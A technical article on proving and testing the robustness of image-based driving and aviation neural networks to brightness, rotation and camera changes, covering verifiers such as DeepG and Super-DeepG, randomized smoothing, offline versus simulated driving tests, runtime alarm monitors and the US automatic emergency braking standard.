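When the transformed images can't all be listed, a tester can use certification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for one image over the whole range. A program first computes a simple set that contains every transformed version of the image, usually along with many images that the transformation would never produce. A verifier, a program that analyzes the network's arithmetic, then calculates limits on the network's output over that set. If every output within those limits satisfies the property, the property holds for every transformed image.

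### Brightness as a straight line

Brightness is the easy case because adding b to every pixel changes each value linearly. In the toy four-pixel classifier from the Stanford slides, brightening the picture by b changes the dog score to 437.9 + 4.9b, the cat score to −96.8 + 1.8b and the ship score to 60.75 + 0.15b. If we ignore clipping, the dog score exceeds the cat score by 534.7 + 3.1b and the ship score by 377.15 + 4.75b. Both margins are positive whenever b is above −79.4, which proves that the label stays the same for every brightness change from −79 to 79, including fractional values.

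The proof can fail if the set is too loose. Suppose the set lets each of the four pixels vary independently by up to 78 from its original value. The dog weights minus the cat weights are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. In the worst case, the first three pixels get darker by 78 while the fourth gets brighter by 78, and the lower bound on dog's lead over cat is 534.7 − 7.1 × 78 = −19.1. Uniform brightening or darkening can't produce that picture, and the actual lead never falls below 292.9 for any uniform brightness change in this range.

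Clipping makes each pixel's line go flat at 0 or 255, which a program can handle by splitting the range at that point. Real networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which bends the lines. Fast verifiers enclose each bend between two straight lines, which loosens the limits a little at every layer. Slower ones treat the two sides of each bend as separate cases, which gives an exact answer but can double the number of cases with every bend.

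### Aircraft on the runway

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* applied the exact verifier Marabou to a classifier that Airbus was developing. The classifier has about 8,000 nonlinear units and labels a 32×32-pixel grayscale image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the researchers tried to prove that those labels would hold.

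One way to verify brightness invariance is to add one extra input, b, in front of the network and connect it to every pixel with a weight of 1. The verifier then has only one unknown number to consider. For contrast, the extra input multiplies each pixel's distance from an average grey.

| Change (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.5 either way | 958 | 139 | 0 |
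| Contrast, multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Pixel noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |

The brightness and noise rows leave out 48 pictures on which the whole analysis timed out. The classifier withstood brightness changes for 87% of the remaining pictures and noise for only 21%, although the brightness limit was ten times larger. Noise is harder to withstand because every pixel can change separately.

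The brightness result applies less to overexposure than it seems to, because the study's formula doesn't clip pixel values. A pixel at 0.8 can rise to 1.3, which preserves differences between pixels that a real washed-out frame would lose. The classifier was also a prototype that Airbus did not intend to use in its products in that form.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a larger network that Boeing built for automatic landing. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million weights. It finds 16 points on the runway, which another program uses to calculate the aircraft's position. The property required all 16 points to stay on exactly the same pixels. For brightness changes of up to 0.05, the verifier proved this for 16 of 20 images and found violations for the other four. For pixel noise of up to 0.001,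 it found violations for eight images and gave no answer for the other twelve within three hours.

The system shrinks the camera's picture from 4000 by 3096 pixels to 112 by 112, so each pixel of the small picture covers nearly 1,000 pixels of the original. Moving a point by one pixel in the small picture could therefore matter, which is a reason to require exactly the same pixel.

### DeepG's lines for one pixel

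Invariance is harder to prove for rotation than for brightness because each pixel's value follows a different curve as the angle changes. Each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a point that moves along an arc through the original, and that value is a blend of the four pixels around the point. The value changes smoothly while the point stays between the same four pixels. When the point crosses into the next group of four, the formula changes and the curve can have a kink.

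Balunović and colleagues use a program called DeepG to enclose each curve between two straight lines. Their example is the value of one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit as the image rotates from 0 to 45 degrees. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the angle φ is in radians, so 45 degrees is about 0.785.

The program first samples some angles and calculates the pixel's value at each. It then finds the straight line that is as close as possible to the sampled values, on average, without going above any of them. In the example, this line is 1.07 − 0.90φ.

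| Angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Lowered line | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The first line is safe at the five samples but not everywhere. At an angle of zero, the line's value is 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value. At 45 degrees, it is 0.36, while the pixel's value is about 0.30.

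The second step calculates how large such errors can be. DeepG limits how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, because samples alone could miss a dip between two of them. If the gap is 0.05 in the middle of a stretch of angles that extends 0.01 radians to each side, and it changes by at most 2 per radian, then it is at least 0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.03 throughout the stretch. DeepG repeats this calculation over the whole range, dividing the stretch with the worst bound on the gap into smaller ones until the result is precise enough.

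In the example, the program finds that the line is too high by at most 0.10, including a margin of 0.02 for the precision of the search. The third step lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way, so the pixel's value is between the two lines at every angle in the range. Because the lines for all pixels depend on the same angle, the verifier keeps some information about how the pixels vary together, which it would lose if each pixel had a fixed interval.

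A method that skips the second step can miss values. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, verify classifiers built from decision trees. In their example, a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 at five angles in a rotation from 0 to 5 degrees, so they let it range from 1 to 6 before adding a margin for lighting. This calculation does not rule out a value of 7 between two of those angles.

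### Splitting the range and failed proofs

A short piece of a curve is closer to a straight line than a long piece is, so programs split the range of angles and prove the property separately for each part. The proof covers the whole range only if it succeeds for every part. *Certified geometric robustness* tested DeepG on 100 handwritten digits, 98 of which the network labelled correctly when upright. With the range split into 6-degree parts, DeepG proved that 86 of those labels stay correct for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. With 1-degree parts, it proved this for all 98.

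The other 12 digits had no violations, even though their first proofs failed. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that with a verifier that encloses the bends, a failed proof leaves the property undecided. Their method encloses each pixel's curve between several connected lines instead of one line above and one below. With parts of 6 degrees, this raised the number of proofs from 86 to 91, so splitting the range helped more on these digits than using a better shape.

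Showing a violation requires finding an angle at which the label changes. Balunović and colleagues looked for one by trying 100 random versions of each picture. In their test on small colour photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, the percentages correspond to 65 proofs, 8 violations and one undecided case among 74 correctly labelled pictures. When they combined small rotations of handwritten digits with changes of size, contrast and brightness, they proved that the label stayed the same for 34% of the digits and found no violations, leaving 66% undecided.

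### Super-DeepG

*Certified geometric robustness*, which researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published in April 2026, presents a faster version of DeepG called Super-DeepG. DeepG searches for its lines and margins step by step. Super-DeepG calculates the best line directly from the samples and divides the range into equal stretches in advance, so a graphics processor can work on all pixels and stretches at once. In the test on handwritten digits, the highest limit on how fast a pixel's value could change was 29 per radian, so a pixel might go from black to mid-grey within one degree. With about 250 stretches per degree, a pixel's value anywhere in a stretch differs from its value in the middle by at most about 0.001.

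Each row of the table covers the first 100 test pictures of a collection. A picture counts as proved only if the network gives the correct label at every angle.

| Pictures | Rotation, either way | Correct when upright | Proved | Super-DeepG, seconds per picture | DeepG, seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30° | 98 | 98 | 0.40 | 210.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10° | 74 | 65 | 7.58 | 2,389.70 |
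| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 5° | 59 | 18 | 3.73 | – |

The difference in running times overstates how much the method improved, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. There is no DeepG time for TinyImageNet because DeepG doesn't scale to those images. The 18% for TinyImageNet comes from only 100 images, so the figure for the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

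These networks are much smaller than any used in a car or an aircraft. They have four to seven main layers and classify pictures between 28 and 64 pixels square. Proofs for larger networks take much longer. For a ResNet-18 with 558,000 units, Balunović and colleagues proved that 82.2% of its correct labels stayed the same under rotations of up to 2 degrees, taking an average of 1,652 seconds per picture. But its developers had trained the network to make proofs easier, and it labelled only 40.2% of upright pictures correctly. Super-DeepG's developers want to verify a system that detects runways during landing, but their method so far covers only classification. They name object detection as the next step.

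### Certified steering angles

A proof for a steering model gives a range of steering angles instead of a label. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) calculated such ranges for a network with NVIDIA's 2016 design, using Udacity's driving images and rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction.

Their verifier is very fast but uses a separate interval for each pixel, so it works poorly on networks not trained for it. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, it proved invariance for at most 23 of the 100 pictures, however finely the Super-DeepG researchers split the range. Yang and colleagues therefore make the proof part of the training. At each step, they choose a random angle, calculate the lowest and highest steering the network could output for angles close to it, and adjust the weights to bring both limits closer to the human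 driver's steering.

| Training | Average error, no proof | Largest average error the proof allows | Average width of the proved range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rotated pictures | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| With the proof in training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout is a common training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. A width of 180 degrees covers everything the network can output, so the proof for the ordinary network gives no information. That network may still steer steadily when the image rotates.

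If the proved range of steering angles for a frame is 5.43 degrees wide, no rotation of up to 2 degrees can change the steering by more than 5.43 degrees, because the range also includes the output for the original frame. The frame then satisfies the invariance property with a tolerance of 5.43 degrees. The 5.43-degree width is an average, so some frames need a larger tolerance.

Whether a tolerance of 5.43 degrees is acceptable depends on whether the angle is measured at the front wheels or the steering wheel. At the front wheels, it would be about ten times the half-degree correction that brings a car back to the middle of its lane. Udacity recorded the angle of the steering wheel, which typically turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels. If Yang and colleagues used the same angle, the tolerance is about 0.4 degrees at the front wheels, which is still almost as large as the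 correction. The test covered only rotation, so it did not prove a limit for steering under changed light.

### Moving the camera

As well as camera roll, the 2026 paper on homographies (formulas for how a picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves) covers a camera that tilts up or down, which rotating a picture can't imitate. For a pixel v rows from the centre and a tilt by θ, the new row is

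$$v' = f\,\frac{v - f\tan\theta}{f + v\tan\theta}$$

where f depends on the lens. The angle now appears below the fraction line as well, so the picture stretches unevenly.

For handwritten digits, the proofs succeeded less often for tilting (5%) than for rolling (61%). One likely reason is that tilting by an angle θ moves the centre of the picture by f tan θ, where f is the focal length, while rolling leaves the centre in place. If f equals the picture's width of 28 pixels, a 5-degree tilt moves the digit by about 2.4 pixels, while a 5-degree roll moves a stroke 10 pixels from the centre by only 0.9 pixels.

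The formula suits a flat traffic sign well, but none of the traffic-sign proofs succeeded, even for rolling. A whole street is harder, because a proof for a car that moves sideways would require knowing how far away everything is.

### Randomized smoothing

All these proofs depend on calculations through the network's layers, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, and gives a statistical guarantee. It makes many randomly changed copies of a picture, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind, for pixel noise. According to *General Lipschitz* (2023), later work extended the method to changes such as brightness shifts.

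For brightness, the program adds a random amount to all the pixels of each copy. The amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If a share p of all possible copies gets the winning label, and p is more than half, that label is certain to win for every brightness shift smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies.

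Suppose σ is 40 levels and 90% of the copies get the label "stop". In the worst case, the other 10% are all at the bright end of the curve, where the program has added more than 1.28 × 40 = 51 levels. If the whole picture gets 51 levels brighter, the middle of the curve moves to that point, and half of the copies get another label. Any smaller shift leaves "stop" with a majority.

In practice the program has to estimate p from a sample. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 copies and allows a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. Even if all 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.933, which gives a limit of 60 levels in the example. If 10,000 copies all agreed, the limit would be about 128 levels. If the lower bound isn't above half, the program gives no label.

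The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, as *Position* (2025) also explains, so a car would have to take the vote while driving. Yang and colleagues say this can take up to 10,000 runs per picture, which at 30 frames per second is up to 300,000 runs per second. They also say the chance of a wrong guarantee may be a problem for safety-critical systems. If that chance were 0.1% per frame, a wrong guarantee could occur about every 33 seconds.

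The argument for brightness works because two shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Clipping and interpolation both break this rule. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that turning a picture twice doesn't give exactly the same result as turning it once by the total angle, so they calculate a limit on the interpolation error and include it in the guarantee. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that these early methods work only for transformations with convenient mathematical properties.

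Smoothing has produced guarantees for much harder cases than exact proofs have. *TSS* (2020) reports guaranteed correct labels under rotation for 97.4% of handwritten digits, 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 figure covers rotations of up to 30 degrees, while Super-DeepG's 65% covers rotations of up to 10 degrees, though on a different network and only 100 images. There are no exact proofs for ImageNet to compare with. The special training used to get the smoothing results lowers accuracy on unchanged images. These results are also several years old, so newer methods may do better.

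In newer work, Niazi and colleagues base their random changes on how similar pictures in a collection differ from one another, rather than on a named transformation. In a test on 100 photographs of faces, their method guaranteed 92% of the labels for "smiling" or "not smiling" at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for standard smoothing. The comparison probably favours their method, because standard noise at the same setting changes a picture much more. The guarantee would also be hard to use for a car's camera, because it doesn't translate into a number of degrees that an engineer could compare with the error in the camera's mount.

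## When a violated invariance is a danger

A violation is a fact about a model's outputs on two images. Anyone who concludes from it that a car is in danger is relying on four premises:

1. The change to the image leaves the correct output the same.
2. The change happens while the system is in use.
3. An error larger than the tolerance takes the car towards a crash.
4. The model behaves on the road as it did on the test images.

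If one of them is false, the violation may still point to a weakness in the model, but it is no longer a reason to expect a crash.

### Harmless changes and likely changes

An engineer can usually judge by eye whether the correct output stays the same when an image is altered. Darkening a frame doesn't change which way the road bends, but turning an arrow upside down changes its meaning. This judgement can be wrong for particular frames. For example, DeepTest reported 130 errors in which the steering was actually safe.

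Testers pay less attention to how often a change happens. A count of brightness violations weights all 200 settings equally, although a car's camera may never produce some of them. Rare violations still matter if the car drives for long enough. At 20 frames per second, a violation on one frame in 100,000 would occur about every 83 minutes.

How often a change occurs matters less if somebody wants the system to fail. Pei and colleagues use their transformations to describe what an attacker can do to an image, and an attacker who controls the lighting can look for a single setting that makes the system fail. To assess the risk of accidents, an engineer has to know which changes will occur in the camera's images and how often.

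### The tolerance in metres

Let δ be an error in the angle of the front wheels, L the distance between the axles, v the speed and τ the number of seconds for which the error lasts. If the tyres grip and nothing corrects the error, the car moves sideways by about

$$y = \frac{(v\tau)^2\tan\delta}{2L}.$$

A steering error of 2.5 degrees at the front wheels, held for one second, moves a car 3.1 metres sideways if the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and has 2.8 metres between its axles. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it would cross the line in about half a second. If the error is 2.5 degrees at the steering wheel instead, and the steering is geared 15 to 1, the front wheels are off by a sixth of a degree and the car moves 0.2 metres sideways in one second.

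Pei and colleagues set their tolerance at 0.1 without giving a unit. Their driving images came from Udacity, and researchers disagree about what Udacity's steering numbers measure. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues adopted DeepTest's interpretation, in which 1 means 25 degrees at the front wheels, and noted that they could not find a unit stated anywhere else. *Deep Steering* (2017) and Heyse and Bouton's *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images* (2016) treat the numbers as steering wheel angles. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) treats them as NVIDIA's 1/r, where r is the turning radius.

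A result in *Deep Steering* helps narrow down what the recorded steering numbers measure. On Udacity's test video, a program that always outputs zero has a root mean squared error of 0.2077, which is therefore the typical size of the recorded numbers. If they were 1/r, the typical bend would have a radius of 4.8 metres, which is tighter than an ordinary car can turn. If 1 meant 25 degrees at the front wheels, the radius would be about 31 metres, which is very tight for a typical bend on an open road. If the numbers are steering wheel angles in radians, the radius is about 200 metres, which is plausible.

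The examples that Pei and colleagues print also suggest that the unit is radians. Three of their models steer by 27, 38 and 44 degrees, which is more than the DeepTest scale's maximum of 25 degrees. This is not conclusive, because a faulty network could give an output above 1, the top of that scale.

| Meaning of 0.1 | Error at the front wheels | Sideways movement after 1 second | Time to move 1 metre |
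|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° at the front wheels | 2.5° | 3.1 m | 0.6 s |
| 2.5° at the steering wheel | 0.17° | 0.2 m | 2.2 s |
| 0.1 radians (5.7°) at the steering wheel | 0.38° | 0.5 m | 1.4 s |

On the most likely interpretation, a model that only just violates the property moves the car half a metre off course in the first second, which leaves some time to correct the error. Many violations are probably much larger. When a brightness change made Rambo steer 25 degrees to the right, the error would have moved the car about 2 metres off course in a second, even if the angle was measured at the steering wheel. In a count of violations, this error has the same weight as an error of 0.11, so testers should report the size of the errors as well as their number.

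For a classifier, the danger depends on what the car does with the label. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 changed its top label for a photograph from "Eskimo dog" to "Cardigan", a breed of corgi. A car should brake for either dog, but a change from "stop sign" to "speed limit sign" is much more serious.

### Brief errors and lasting errors

The formula assumes that nothing corrects the error, but each new image a steering model receives reflects its earlier steering. Suppose the front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to the right for a single frame, a twentieth of a second. The car moves less than a centimetre sideways, but it now points 0.9 degrees to the right. It will drift 0.3 metres every second if the model then keeps the wheels straight, but the error will fade if the model detects the slight angle of the lane and steers back.

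Codevilla and co-authors (2018) state that a consistent bias in one direction eventually causes a crash. This is true of a model that ignores its position in the lane, but one that reacts to its position can settle off-centre instead. Suppose the model steers back by 0.5 degrees for every metre the car is from the centre, and low sun adds a constant pull of 0.25 degrees to the right. The car drifts until the correction equals the pull, half a metre from the centre. A pull of 0.5 degrees would hold it a metre from the centre, with its wheels over the line.

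How long an error lasts depends on its cause. A crooked camera mount tilts every frame, while the car's body leans only during a bend. Overexposure at a tunnel exit may last a second. In the VeriVis tests, brightness violations appeared and disappeared without an obvious pattern as the brightness setting changed, so on a road with changing light many might last only a few frames. A rotation violation caused by the mount therefore seems more dangerous than a brightness violation of the same size, unless the light stays the same for a long time.

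### Recorded frames and simulated drives

In offline, or open-loop, testing, the model runs on recorded video, so the next frame shows where the human driver went, whatever the model outputs. In closed-loop testing, the model's output steers a real or simulated car and so determines what the camera records next.

Codevilla and co-authors trained 45 steering models that differed in amount of data, number of layers and training method. Each model then drove in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic and weather, with 25 trips per evaluation and an automated expert controlling the speed. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the correlation between a model's average squared error on recorded frames and its share of completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). This figure covers only the half of the models with the lowest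 errors, and leaving out the rest tends to weaken a correlation because the remaining models are more alike.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recorded frames included views from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These side views test whether a model can steer back after an error, a situation that a front camera on a well-driven car rarely records. Adding up the errors over several successive frames did not improve the correlation, which is surprising if lasting errors are the dangerous ones.

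Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. The first typically crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and on the recorded frames it made a large, brief error in a bend. A brief error can therefore be dangerous even with feedback.

The same study offers some evidence that training for invariance improves driving. One model completed 1 of 25 trips (4%) in the unfamiliar town, while a version trained on images with altered brightness, contrast and colour tone, plus blur and noise, completed 9 of 25 (36%). The study does not separate the effect of brightness from that of the other changes.

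Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on each of 90 scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather. They generated the scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan, which they connected to three models from Udacity's contest, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. A model failed the simulated drive if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. It failed the offline test, which used images of the same scenario, if its average steering error was 0.1 or more.

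| Model | Drives that failed | Of these, offline test also failed | Offline test failed but drive passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 1 |

The two tests gave different results in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In nearly all of these conflicting cases, the model passed the offline test but then left its lane. In one scenario, the error was below 1 degree on every image, but the errors added up and the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

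Of the 76 offline failures, 74 matched a failed drive. This suggests that large errors lead to crashes, but the evidence is weaker than that match rate implies because 83% of all the drives failed. The errors were also averaged over whole scenarios, so the result doesn't show what happens after a violation on a single frame.

The offline limit was probably too high. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 0.1, which they took to mean 2.5 degrees, as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. This is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but a car with its front wheels turned by 2.5 degrees follows a curve and moves about 4 metres. A limit of 0.025 would match one metre, but almost every scenario would then fail, because the three models' average errors on real test images were between 0.034 and 0.055. Ul Haq and colleagues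 report that a limit of 0.05 does not change their conclusion.

The uncertainty about the steering unit could also have affected the simulated drives. If Udacity's steering values are in radians at the steering wheel, but the simulator treated 1 as 25 degrees, the car turned too sharply or too gently, and this mismatch could have caused some of the 224 failures.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions where the offline test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of how well simulation tests carry over to physical cars, likewise calls offline testing of driving networks ineffective in production, because nobody can trace in advance how small errors lead to a failure.

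### Newer driving models

These steering models are old, but the problem persists in newer designs. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of a system, all with a camera and some also with a laser sensor, on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two error measures had correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study. In the newer study, their correlations were only 0.22 and 0.56, measured against a driving score that also penalises collisions and traffic violations.

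Aich and colleagues' own measure reached a correlation of 0.69. To calculate it, they run the network several times on each frame with random parts switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. Errors count for more on frames where the outputs vary a lot. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks instead of switching off parts of one. Giving more weight to violations on frames where the model is already unsure might also improve invariance tests, since those violations may be more likely to lead to trouble, but they did not test this.

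They also drove small remote-controlled vehicles, including one on a pedestrian plaza. On these longer outdoor routes, their measure predicted completed trips best, but the ordinary average error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better.

Offline tests can work well for other parts of a driving system. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors in the same simulated car and found that all the offline measures correlated strongly with how well the car drove. This may be because another vehicle's position has one correct value, whereas a small steering error can be harmless or fatal depending on what happens next. The risk that a violation will cause a crash may therefore be easier to assess for a detector than for a steering network.

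These studies measure the error in a model's output. They don't change a frame's brightness or rotation and then check whether a violated invariance predicts a crash. Zhang and colleagues' simulator test came closer to doing this, but it used generated snow.

### Generated images as evidence about roads

A model's failure on an image that no camera would record may not show how the model would perform on the road. To test whether this is a problem for simulated images, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios that resembled Udacity's test video and matched 92 of them to stretches of real video with similar steering. They then compared each model's average error on the simulated images with its error on the matching real ones.

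| Model | Average error on real test images | Average difference, simulated and real | Pairs that differ by 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.034 | 0.027 | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 0.055 | 0.080 | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.039 | 0.023 | 96.7% |

They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute. This is doubtful for Chauffeur, whose average difference is larger than the error the test is meant to measure. In every pair that differed by more than 0.1, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had learned the textures of real photographs too closely. A tester who used only simulated images would find errors that Chauffeur wouldn't make on the road. The comparison also covered only sunny scenes, so it doesn't show whether simulated rain or dusk is a reliable substitute.

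Images that aren't valid as tests can still be useful for training. *Deep Steering* mirrored its training frames, which put the yellow lane marking on the wrong side of the car and reversed the text on signs. After further training on mirrored frames alone, the error on real frames rose from 0.0637 to 0.0698. A final round on the original frames lowered it to 0.0609, slightly below the error before the mirrored training.

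Tests on edited images can also make a model look better than it is. The share of lesions on which the melanoma classifier was inconsistent was about twice as high across real photographs as across edited ones. Testers can check for this problem in a car camera by parking the car, tilting the camera by 2 degrees, recording the same scene again and comparing the model's output with its output for a digitally rotated frame. If the two outputs agree over many scenes, the digital test is probably a fair substitute for physically tilting that camera.

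*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) covers more than 90 papers on the wider problem of testing whole driving systems. Over 30 of them are about closing the gap between simulation and reality, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) also surveys.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

When glare hides the road, the system should notice the problem instead of having to keep its steering constant. The requirement becomes:

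$$|f(T(x;c)) - f(x)| \le t \quad \text{or the system raises an alarm on } T(x;c).$$

After an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or hand over to the driver. The requirement also needs a limit on alarms in normal driving, since a system that always raises an alarm would otherwise satisfy it.

Invariance can itself provide the alarm. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, describe a monitor that alters each camera frame while the car drives, runs the steering model on the altered frame and compares the two outputs. It can dim the frame, raise its contrast, add noise, blur it or mirror it. For the first four changes, the score is the difference between the two outputs. For the mirrored frame m(x), the steering should reverse, so the score is

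$$u = |-f(x) - f(m(x))|.$$

The monitor adds up the scores of recent frames, giving the newest a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, so that lasting inconsistencies raise the total more than brief ones. If it uses four frames, a single score of 1 adds at most 1 to the total, while four in a row add up to 2.08. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold based on the highest score in the training data.

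Each altered frame needs one extra run of the model. A model with memory, such as Chauffeur, also needs a separate copy of its memory for the altered frames, so that they don't affect the real steering.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested the monitor on a small four-wheeled robot that followed lanes of coloured tape indoors, and on recordings from a simulator. They made the robot leave its lane by altering its camera images, changing its surroundings or training its model badly. At best, the monitor detected 65% of the failures with external causes and all of those caused by faulty training. On the simulator recordings, the figures were 54% and 88%. The monitor therefore seems better at detecting a badly trained model than a difficult scene.

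Ayerdi and colleagues say that the monitor must use only altered images that the system should be able to handle, because otherwise it will raise useless alarms. They adjusted the strength of each change to stay within what they expected the model to tolerate. If an engineer dims the images too much, the monitor will raise alarms even when nothing is wrong with the road.

A monitor of this kind can also fail to raise an alarm when the camera image is blank. Blurring or mirroring a completely white frame doesn't change it. If the model steers straight ahead on white frames, its outputs agree exactly in both comparisons. Dimming turns white into grey, but a model that also steers straight ahead on grey frames will pass that comparison too. The system therefore needs a separate check for blank frames, which could be as simple as counting the pixels at 0 or 255.

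Another kind of monitor, SelfOracle, uses a network that compresses each frame and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the frame is unlike the training data. SelfOracle can detect unfamiliar weather but not a badly trained steering model, because its only input is the images. In Ayerdi and colleagues' tests, their own monitor did at least as well as SelfOracle, but the two detect different faults and a car could use both.

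An alarm also has to come early enough for the driver to act. Ul Haq and colleagues use 2.7 seconds as a cautious estimate of the time a driver needs to react and brake. In that time, a car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres, and a constant error of 0.1 radians at the steering wheel would move it 3.5 metres sideways, a full lane. A handover that begins when the steering goes wrong is therefore too late, so the system has to warn the driver as soon as its view gets worse. A US investigation of Tesla also concerns this kind of early warning. Slowing down gives the driver more room, because the sideways movement grows with the square of the speed. At 10 metres per second, the same error moves the car about 0.9 metres in 2.7 seconds, roughly to the edge of its lane.

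## What rules and investigations ask of deployed systems

The US standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to avoid a collision in each of certain specified lighting conditions. A regulator could also require invariance, for example by requiring that a car's steering change by at most half a degree when the light changes, but this standard doesn't. A US investigation of Tesla concerns whether the system detected conditions in which its cameras had too little visibility and warned the driver.

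Other bodies have their own texts, including the UN regulations on automated driving, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 on vehicle safety, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, European aviation guidance and the EU AI Act. The US standard does not show what those texts require.

### Braking for a pedestrian in the dark

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards and investigates defects. In May 2024, it published its standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The standard covers cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms.

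In the pedestrian tests, a car drives in a straight line towards a mannequin on a dry track.

| Mannequin | Car's speed, km/h | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, reaching the middle of the car's path | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the right, reaching a quarter of the way across | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
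| Adult standing in the path | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 | Day and dark |

"Day" means at least 2,000 lux at the road surface, and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Neither figure includes the car's own lights. The dark tests use the low beams and, separately, the high beams. Subtracting 100 from every pixel of an image doesn't reproduce these dark conditions.

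To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the mannequin. For the standing adult, with speed v in km/h and light E in lux, the requirement is

$$\text{no contact} \quad \text{for every } v \in [10, 55] \text{ and every } E \le 0.2 \text{ or } E \ge 2000.$$

This has the same form as Pei and colleagues' definition of safety, with a range of conditions and a checker that returns true or false. The standard uses "any" to mean "for every", as in any test speed in the range and any light level at or below 0.2 lux. A carmaker doesn't know which values NHTSA will choose, so it has to design for all of them, although NHTSA can only test a sample.

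The checker tests for contact with the mannequin but does not compare the car's behaviour in the dark with its behaviour by day. At 55 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop. If it starts braking 25 metres from the mannequin by day and 15 metres from it in the dark, it passes both tests, but it would violate an invariance property that allowed the braking point to move by at most 5 metres. A car that always starts braking at 10 metres would satisfy that property but hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h in both tests.

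The standard's approach seems better for pedestrian safety, because people can recognize a collision as a failure without a metamorphic relation.

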